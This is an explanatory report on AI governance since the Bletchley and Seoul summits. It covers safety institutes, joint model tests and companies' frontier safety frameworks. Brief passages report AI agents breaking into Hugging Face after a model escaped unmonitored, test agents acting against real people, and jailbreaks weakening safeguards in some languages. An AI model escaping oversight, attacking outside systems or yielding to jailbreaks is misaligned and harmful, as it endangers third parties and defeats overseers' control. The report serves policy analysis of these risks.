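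Governments now have a forum that includes both the United States and China, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. Its first session, open to all 193 member states, met in Geneva in July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*), and the next is due in New York in May 2027. In November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). That framework could include risk thresholds, but governments would need to assign someone to draft them, which they did not do at Seoul.

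## What became of the safety institutes and their network?

Governments built safety institutes, and in November 2024 ten members launched an international network of them. The network works on testing methods. The published record doesn't show it testing any model before release, although pre-release testing was the main idea at Bletchley. That testing depends on agreements between individual institutes and companies, mostly in the UK and the United States, and those agreements can fail. In September 2026, for example, the White House interrupted the British institute's access to new American models for 17 days.

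### The testing plan from Bletchley

The plan came from a session on 2 November 2023, where ten governments and the EU met ten AI companies. According to the UK government's record, governments accepted an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models from their own countries. The tests, run before and after release, would cover capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing capability "depending on their circumstances", to work towards shared methods and standards, and to help developing countries learn to test models.

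The plan could only work if companies cooperated. A week later, a written statement to the UK Parliament reported that companies had agreed to support independent testing of the next version of their models, and that companies at the summit had committed to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute test models before release. Neither document specifies how long testers would have, how much of a model they could examine, or what would happen if they found something dangerous.

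Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US institute at almost the same time, on 1 November, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. The British institute published its first results in May 2024, for five unnamed language models. Computer Weekly reported that none of them could do more complex, time-consuming tasks without human oversight. All five were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

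### What does an institute do in an evaluation?

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) explains the method in detail. NAAIMES is the current acronym of the institutes' network, whose members wrote the guide for outside testers and drew on their own work. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. The main steps are these:

1. The testers decide why they are testing, for instance to compare two models or to judge whether one could help with cyberattacks. They then define exactly what they want to measure.
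2. They choose a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks. A benchmark on which all the leading models score near the top is no use for telling them apart. Testers also consider whether a model may have seen the questions in training.
3. They fix the procedure, including the wording of the prompts and the scoring rules. The scoring has to be the same for every model, but the prompts can differ.
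4. They try to bring out the model's best performance, which specialists call capability elicitation. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, so testers who skip this step may underestimate it.
5. They write the code, run the test, record the results and look for bugs. They also check the automated grades against human grades on a sample.

The guide doesn't cover interpreting results, testing AI agents or trying to break a model's safeguards. It also excludes uplift studies and measurements of a model's propensities, the evaluations closest to the severe risks that ministers named at Seoul. Testers need an uplift study to learn whether a model helps people make chemical weapons, and they need to measure a model's propensities as well as its abilities to learn whether it would evade human oversight.

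Individual institutes do some of this work themselves. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American centre, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

Testing can also cause harm. After agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations acted against real people in 2026, the British institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most testing around 1 October, after it had tightened controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring, as it explained in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). (AISI is the institute's acronym.)

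### On what terms do institutes get access?

The British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department and relies on developers' goodwill. It also makes written agreements with some developers, such as a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that it lists among its recent work.

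The American centre also relies on agreements, the first of which it made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated the first two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the new agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and targeted research.

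Access is less clearly voluntary in the United States. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, and the order ruled out a licensing regime. But later that month, *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that the White House was asking OpenAI to stagger a release before the process existed. Two weeks earlier, it had sent Anthropic an export control directive. A company that knows the government can restrict its exports may find it hard to refuse a request. By August, officials planned to review only "closed" models, which their developers tightly control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

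The EU has stronger legal powers than the other members of the network. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself and to fine a developer that refuses access.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

In the Seoul Statement of Intent, leaders expressed an ambition to develop an international network. Officials launched one, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its *Mission statement* (2024), the participants wrote that they were "affirming and building on" the Seoul text, which is good evidence that the text contributed to the network.

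The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Germany and Italy had agreed to the Statement of Intent and were potential members, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* explains that the last place went to Kenya, which had not agreed to it. Germany and Italy are connected to the network indirectly through the EU. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the launch also came with more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

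### The joint tests

The network has published three joint tests.

| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October to November 2024 | Published February 2025 | Published July 2025 |
| Lead institutes | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (cybersecurity) |
| Other participants | Remaining members gave input | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, UK | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
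| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | For fraud and data leaks, one closed and one open model, both unnamed |
| Subject | School maths, reading, and ability in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages | Safety of agents in nine languages, and cybersecurity |

The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also list Japan among the leads of the later two.

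In the pilot, the three lead institutes, from the US, the UK and Singapore, gave the same model the same maths problems, but the model's scores differed by more than five percentage points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains how the institutes compared code and logs to find out why. They had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final answer. After they removed these differences, the score in Singapore's test rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the 96.4% in the American test and the 94.8% in the British one.

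On the reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote their prompts in different ways. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, where the testers had spent more time improving the prompts. Such differences are a practical problem for shared capability thresholds. If governments had set one at 80 on this test, the model would have crossed it only in the United States.

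For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. An AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, a model would give a warning and then provide part of the harmful instructions. The results are only indicative because they come from a single run with few human graders.

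Agents did much worse in the third test. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave them 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to complete it. In English, agents were unable to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some agents also noticed that the tools were simulated.

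The AI graders were also unreliable. They disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an institute that relied on automated grading in those languages could judge an agent safer than it was.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined who did what in the three tests. The lead institutes always ran the models. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU also ran some tests of their own. The EU was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Lack of money can't fully explain this, since Canada is a rich country. Kenya's role grew from grading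 answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore's institute ran and scored them.

The United States helped to lead the pilot test, but its role shrank afterwards. Adan and colleagues count it as a participant in the second test, while Vij and colleagues do not. It did not take part in the third.

None of the three reports mentions an unreleased model. This made sense for work on methods, since anyone can run an open model and publish the results. But it means the joint tests did not carry out the Bletchley plan for testing before release.

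### New names and different work

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, wanting it to focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or free speech. That June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial systems.

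The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names but continued to test frontier models, and the American centre signed up more companies than before. The British institute, AISI, also began to work on how companies develop models, because some risks now appear before a model is finished. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI proposed to help companies establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

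The network's work changed more. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to a new focus on the science of measurement. The UK became Network Coordinator, the nearest equivalent to a chair. The membership is the same as at launch.

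Since then the network has published guidance but no new joint tests. In February 2026 members agreed on a list of practices and open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. They completed the *Best Practice* guide for a meeting in Seoul that summer. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also introduces three papers by members: Singapore's on testing whole products rather than only the models inside them, Canada's on what evaluators should disclose, and France's on what to do first when money and time are short. The network plans to work on agents next.

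Adan and colleagues found no published network test after July 2025. Singapore's institute describes a smaller follow-up on how agents leak data during routine tasks in *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*.

Institutes also cooperate in pairs. On 13 October 2026, the UK and Canada renewed their May 2024 partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists their priorities. The two governments will develop compatible AI security standards and share more information, using the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports. Their institutes will regularly discuss frontier capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. Six of the network's ten members are outside Five Eyes, so the most sensitive information is likely to stay within a smaller group.

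The partnership is less definite about staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which the two governments will only "explore". Governments at Bletchley had already planned to "explore arrangements for skills exchange and secondments", so the promise on staff exchanges had barely advanced in three years.

### Which steps in the Statement of Intent did governments take?

Paragraph 2.4 of the Statement of Intent, as published by the UK government, lists seven optional steps. The table compares these steps with what the institutes are publicly known to have done, though they may have done more in private.

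| Step | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use existing initiatives | Taken | The joint tests used public benchmarks, and the network's guide builds on an American one |
| Strengthen each other's capacity | Partly taken | Members tested together and wrote guidance, but Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs |
| Share information about models | Partly taken | Members shared results on models that were mostly open; there is no public record of regular sharing before release |
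| Monitor harms and incidents | Not taken jointly | The UK reported its own testing incident, but the network has no public incident record |
| Exchange or create evaluations and data sets | Taken | Members translated thousands of prompts and wrote new tasks |
| Set up shared technical resources | Taken | The second test's data sets are public, and several institutes use Inspect, the UK's testing software |
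| Promote research security | Partly taken | Canada's paper covers which test details to withhold, and the UK published its new security controls |

Governments did best at sharing tests and software, since this was easy and didn't require any company's consent. They shared less about particular models, because developers may consider that information confidential, and about incidents, because these can embarrass a company or an institute.

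Some sharing of methods would probably have happened without the Seoul Statement of Intent, though perhaps not among ten members. Computer Weekly noted in May 2024 that the British and American institutes were already working together.

### Is voluntary access enough?

The main advantage of voluntary access is speed. The British institute published test results about six months after its launch, whereas a law would probably have taken longer just to pass. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the institute highly effective and note that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

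Voluntary access may also let testers see more than a legal requirement would. A law has to specify what a company must hand over, and a company that dislikes the law may provide nothing more, while one that wants an institute's help may show it unfinished models or discuss problems it has not made public. Access to unfinished models matters more if, as the British institute argues, risks now appear during development.

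An obvious weakness of voluntary testing is that a company can refuse it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit a model to the British institute for the second time within a month. A company can also influence the test without refusing it. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in a 2024 post, quoted by Computer Weekly, that the limits of voluntary testing also affect how evaluators design their tests. Evaluators it interviewed thought that current practice suited companies better than the public or regulators.

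Adan and colleagues consider an evaluation independent only if the evaluator can repeat it, keep testing over time, and publish freely. An institute that could lose access at any moment does not fully meet this standard, and it has a reason to avoid annoying the companies it tests.

Another government can also interfere with an institute's access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. It had reversed its decision by 11 October (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The United States had taken part in the Bletchley session, where governments planned to collaborate on testing and share results with countries where a model would be used. The US request went against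 the purpose of that plan but did not break it outright, since the plan set no deadlines and allowed for security concerns.

A British law requiring access might not have prevented this. American companies would have had to choose between their own government's request and a foreign law. The UK could have put pressure on them to comply by keeping untested models off its market, but it would then have lost the use of those models. The United States could legislate much more effectively, because most frontier developers are there.

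Voluntary access is therefore enough for the scientific cooperation promised in the Statement of Intent, much of which needs only open models. But at Bletchley governments also accepted a role in ensuring that evaluations take place, which they can't fulfil if developers are free to refuse. Even guaranteed access would only produce test results, and the Bletchley plan did not commit anyone to delay a model that did badly.

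## What did companies promise at Seoul, and have they kept it?

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits set in advance. Four more companies joined later. At the last full count, in December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. Most of the frameworks are vague, and outsiders mostly can't tell how far companies follow them. By mid-2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped their promises to pause work on a model that became too dangerous.

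### Why company promises matter

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments contain the most concrete promises from either summit. Companies said they would set thresholds by a fixed date and stop work on a model if they couldn't make it safe enough, whereas ministers at Seoul only planned to develop proposals on thresholds. But in the Seoul Declaration, leaders merely "note" these commitments, so no state guarantees them, and no government has said it would step in if a company broke its word.

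Companies promised to take input from their home governments on thresholds and to share with them details that were too sensitive to publish.

The British government already had reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release, but three had not yet given the UK's institute that access. Asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, the UK's science department said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

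### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which groups eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies manage risk effectively (I to V), the second is that they are accountable (VI), and the third is that they are open with outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

| | What each company would do | What limits the promise |
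|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release | Before and during training, only "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models come | The company chooses the thresholds |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | No minimum standard |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model | The company judges the remaining risk |
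| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | No amount |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | The company decides what is sufficient |
| VII | Publish how it is carrying out the commitments | It may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to check its risk assessments and its adherence to its framework | "If at all" |

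Commitment IV is the strongest. Companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds, and they made no exception for what competitors do. But a company that set a very high threshold could keep this promise without ever halting development or deployment.

Companies also said their approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science was still developing, but they committed to publishing any changes and their reasons.

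Besides the eight Seoul commitments, companies affirmed a list of current good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The list is nearly the same as the eight commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023.

### Who published a framework?

Nine of the first sixteen companies are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu AI (China).

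The American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), three days before the deadline for publishing a framework. The UK government's web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists these additions but no withdrawals.

Twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025, according to METR (2025), though xAI had published only a draft. The running list on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows what the other eight companies had done.

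| Status in March 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (draft) |
| Published something related | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

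METR's list had the same names in December 2025, except that xAI had replaced its draft with a final version. So no company that missed the deadline had met its commitment ten months later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts eight of the twenty companies as having broken their commitment. Others count six, because they leave out IBM and Samsung. Eight is the better figure, since the companies promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks", and neither IBM nor Samsung had published one.

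The record looks worse against the full list of promises. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the first sixteen companies had not kept all of theirs. It named Meta and xAI among them, although both had published a document.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most recent check, covers only some of the companies. Using evidence up to 3 June 2026, it found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had not published a framework, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated theirs. No later public count appears to cover 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute. Two large Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never joined the commitments.

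All eight companies without a framework chose to make the promise, and the four latecomers did so just before it fell due. Some of the eight could perhaps fairly argue that they have no frontier models, the only models the commitments cover. But they could easily have published a short statement that their models were not yet at the frontier, with a threshold for when that would change.

The summit probably caused some of this publishing. The earliest frameworks came before it, starting with Anthropic's in September 2023. But METR's comparison of frameworks covered only three companies in 2024 and twelve by March 2025. Some of the nine added companies might have written a framework anyway, though a shared public deadline is the most obvious reason for so many to do it within a year.

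### What is in a framework?

Most frameworks set capability thresholds and state which protections the company must have in place when a model reaches each one. Zhang and colleagues, following the writer Holden Karnofsky, call these "if-then commitments". Some thresholds cover weapons and cyberattacks, and others cover AI that can do AI research.

For cyberattacks, Meta describes a model that could break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

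In the most detailed study of these documents, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded all twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the four areas the criteria cover, another scored the fourth, and two more checked every score for consistency.

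Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%).

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and describing risks | 16% | 47% |
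| Setting limits on risk and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The highest scores are in governance, mainly because a few companies do parts of it well. Anthropic, for example, scored 75% for having a senior officer responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Companies are weakest at setting limits on risk. None scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, although commitment II calls for that kind of limit. Companies also had almost no process for finding new kinds of risk, and their plans for preventing loss of control consisted mostly of open research questions.

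Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly. They also gave credit for describing a process, even if it might not work. Their benchmark is deliberately demanding, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The 18% figure therefore doesn't mean that the companies are 18% safe, or that they kept 18% of their Seoul promises. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write the framework that came third, which is a possible conflict of interest.

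### How did companies do on their White House promises?

Ten of the twenty Seoul companies had already made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which offer a useful comparison. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined sixteen companies that had agreed to them. The study divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders for finding flaws. A company scored a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described.

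The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies scoring zero.

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised, and gave the full point for any adequate document. Stelling and colleagues graded how thorough the promises themselves were, against a standard that no company had agreed to meet. The two averages therefore don't show that companies kept their White House promises three times as well.

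In the White House study, a zero means that a company published no adequate evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they protect model weights. Their real record on security could therefore be much better than 17%, but the public has no way of knowing.

The Seoul text partly corrects one weakness of the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues criticised the earlier commitments for not requiring companies to report on how they had carried them out, and suggested a public report six months later. At Seoul, companies agreed to publish a framework within about nine months, but a framework mostly describes what a company intends to do rather than what it has done.

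### Which companies have weakened their terms?

OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, it would consider releasing one with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar.

xAI's final framework, from August 2025, left out specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

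Anthropic made the most prominent change. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023, five of them numbered 3.0 or later.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from earlier promises to pause, and called the pattern a "moving goalpost". The institute isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But other sources also report the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

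Revisions have also improved some frameworks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the April 2025 version, found the new structure more sensible than the old one and praised the framework for covering risks from misaligned models inside the company. Google DeepMind has added manipulation and misalignment to its framework.

A company has a much stronger case that it is keeping the Seoul commitments when it changes a method, such as by replacing an outdated test, than when it abandons a pause. The text allows approaches to evolve, and Anthropic, for one, gave its reasons for its changes in public. But not developing or deploying an intolerably risky model is the commitment itself. The text also gives "the evolving state of the science" as the ground for changes, which doesn't include a competitor's behaviour.

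A company could still comply with the literal text by raising its threshold or measuring only the risk its model adds to what rivals have already released. Since companies choose their own thresholds, a breach is hard to prove. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's changes seem contrary to what governments and the public could reasonably have understood the text to mean in May 2024.

### Are the companies' reasons good?

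Companies give several reasons for vague or changing terms, and some are better than others.

Immature science may explain some of the companies' poor results, but not those on governance. Cohere, for example, left out the risk of AI acting autonomously because studies of it lacked mature methods and clear theories of how harm would happen. Immaturity may also explain why even the best practices on setting limits reach only 39%. But a company needs no new science to appoint a risk officer or decide who can stop a release, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Some companies also wrote much firmer terms than others with the same science available, which is further evidence against this explanation.

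**Fixed rules go out of date.** OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argued that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models became more capable. This is plausible, because a company that banned every model above a certain capability would eventually have nothing to release, even if it could make those models safe. But a framework that relies on safeguards has to specify how good they must be. The critical review found that OpenAI's generally didn't, and concluded that it therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

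Anthropic cited collective action problems when it dropped its pause. If a careful company stops while its rivals continue, the world may be no safer, and the company loses its influence over how others build AI. This is a serious argument, and probably the best of the companies' reasons.

However, competition was already intense when the companies signed in May 2024. The shared text was partly meant to let each company stop, knowing that the others had promised to do the same. If every company makes its promise depend on its rivals, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could gradually weaken standards.

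A company that accepts the argument could also make a narrower promise. It could promise not to release a dangerous model while continuing its research, or specify which rival's conduct would free it from its promise and who would verify that conduct. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had expressed support for a coordinated pause under certain conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, these proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

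The Seoul commitments make no exception for open-weight models, and Meta, which has released several, has published a framework. Mistral told Axios that its customers can add the safety controls they need because its models are open-weight, and that independent scrutiny of open models prevents a few companies from deciding in secret what is safe. Mistral was criticising the institute's grading, but the same argument would be a weak excuse for its missing framework. Malicious users can remove controls as easily as honest ones can add them, and Mistral can't recall a model after release. If anything, this makes assessment before release more important.

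Commitment VII allows companies to withhold sensitive details, such as those that would help someone steal model weights. But the need for secrecy doesn't justify being vague about who makes decisions, and companies can show sensitive evidence to an outside reviewer in confidence.

### Do companies follow their own frameworks?

METR's list shows which companies have published a framework, and Stelling and colleagues give a partial answer on whether those frameworks are any good. Nobody has a general answer on whether companies follow them.

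There are a few known cases on each side. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for help with weapons, so it strengthened its security and its protection against misuse, as its framework required. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. In both cases, a threshold led to more protection, which is the purpose of the frameworks, and neither company abandoned the model.

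xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

OpenAI's safety framework did not prevent its agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI ignored its framework or wrote one that didn't cover the situation.

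OpenAI responded by requiring closer monitoring of its most capable training runs and starting to rewrite its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it, but the company was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

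Companies also report on themselves. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that most of the policies and safeguards in its framework were fully in operation, which may be accurate but is the company's own account. California and the EU now require large developers to have frameworks, which gives regulators a reason to check such statements.

### What would an outside compliance review add?

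In a third-party compliance review, an independent reviewer compares what a company did with what its framework said it would do. The reviewer would read internal test results and records of decisions, interview staff, and look for skipped steps, then report to the company's board, a regulator or the public. Zhang and colleagues mention Homewood and colleagues' proposal for such reviews and Schuett's related argument for internal audits. Schuett argues that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially because pausing a model is so expensive.

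A review would remove the main limitation of the studies above. Stelling and colleagues can't distinguish a company with good practices but a sparse document from one that ignores its detailed document, but a reviewer with access to internal records could. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, a reviewer could have checked whether OpenAI's rules required it to monitor the model.

Companies have begun to let outsiders assess their safety work. Anthropic's framework includes outside reviews of whether it follows its procedures. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will examine how well its models are aligned and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. This is valuable, but narrower than checking every promise in OpenAI's framework.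 An assessor could find that a safeguard works well without checking whether the company followed its own procedure before a release.

These arrangements are voluntary, as is the safety institutes' access to models. The public has less reason to trust a favourable result if the company chooses and pays the reviewer, though OpenAI's arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

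Reviews would also be only as useful as the frameworks they check. A reviewer can find out whether a company ran a test before release or its risk officer approved the decision. But if the company wrote in its framework only that it "may consider" a pause, it complies whether it pauses or not.

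## Which cases do the declarations not cover?

The four state texts contain no rules on military use, on releasing model weights openly, or on who pays when an AI system causes harm across a border. They are also unclear about models that a company uses only internally. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nothing in the texts obliged a government to warn others, investigate, share its findings or stop the model. Governments did some of these things anyway, either under their own laws or because they needed no special power to do them.

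### Models that never leave the company

In paragraph 1.2 of the Ministerial Statement (reproduced by The World and Japan Database), ministers accept a role in setting up frameworks for the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. Leaders had used almost the same phrase the day before in the Statement of Intent (published by the UK government), where they praised institutes that advance safety "for commercially and publicly available AI systems".

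A company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it, and may never release it at all. The ministers' frameworks would cover the "design, development, deployment and use" of available models, so a government could reasonably apply them to the period before a product's release. It would be much harder to apply them to a prototype that the company never intends to release.

Other passages have no such limit. Ministers accepted a role in promoting external evaluations of risky models "developed in our jurisdictions", whether or not they are for sale. The warning in paragraph 1.4 about models that evade human oversight isn't limited to products either. The Bletchley Declaration says that safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle". Internal models are therefore part of the danger that governments described, but the main passage on how governments would manage it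 probably doesn't cover them.

### Military use, open weights and liability

The Bletchley Declaration begins with a list of areas where AI is already in use, such as housing, transport, health and justice, but the list omits defence. None of the later texts mentions armed forces, and even the passage on chemical and biological weapons covers only AI that helps "non-state actors".

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the declarations don't expressly exclude military use. Read literally, paragraph 1.2 would cover an army that uses a commercial model, but not a model built solely for a defence ministry. Ministers very probably didn't mean this wording to open their armed forces to outside scrutiny.

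The lack of a measurable definition of frontier AI matters most for models slightly behind the most advanced ones, because a government can plausibly say that those models aren't frontier AI. The United States has had a similar problem domestically. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the White House's framework for reviewing new models essentially relied on developers to know when they were making a frontier model.

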